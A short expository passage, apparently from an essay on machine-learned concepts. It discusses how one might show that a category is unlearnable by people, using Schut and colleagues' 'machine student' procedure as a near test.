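The last degree is the hardest to establish, because people might succeed with more examples, better training or a different expert. The best evidence would be a category that a second network learns quickly from examples that people have studied without success. Schut and colleagues' method is close to such a test. They used the machine student to find concepts that people might learn, but researchers could use the same procedure to look for concepts that people can't learn.
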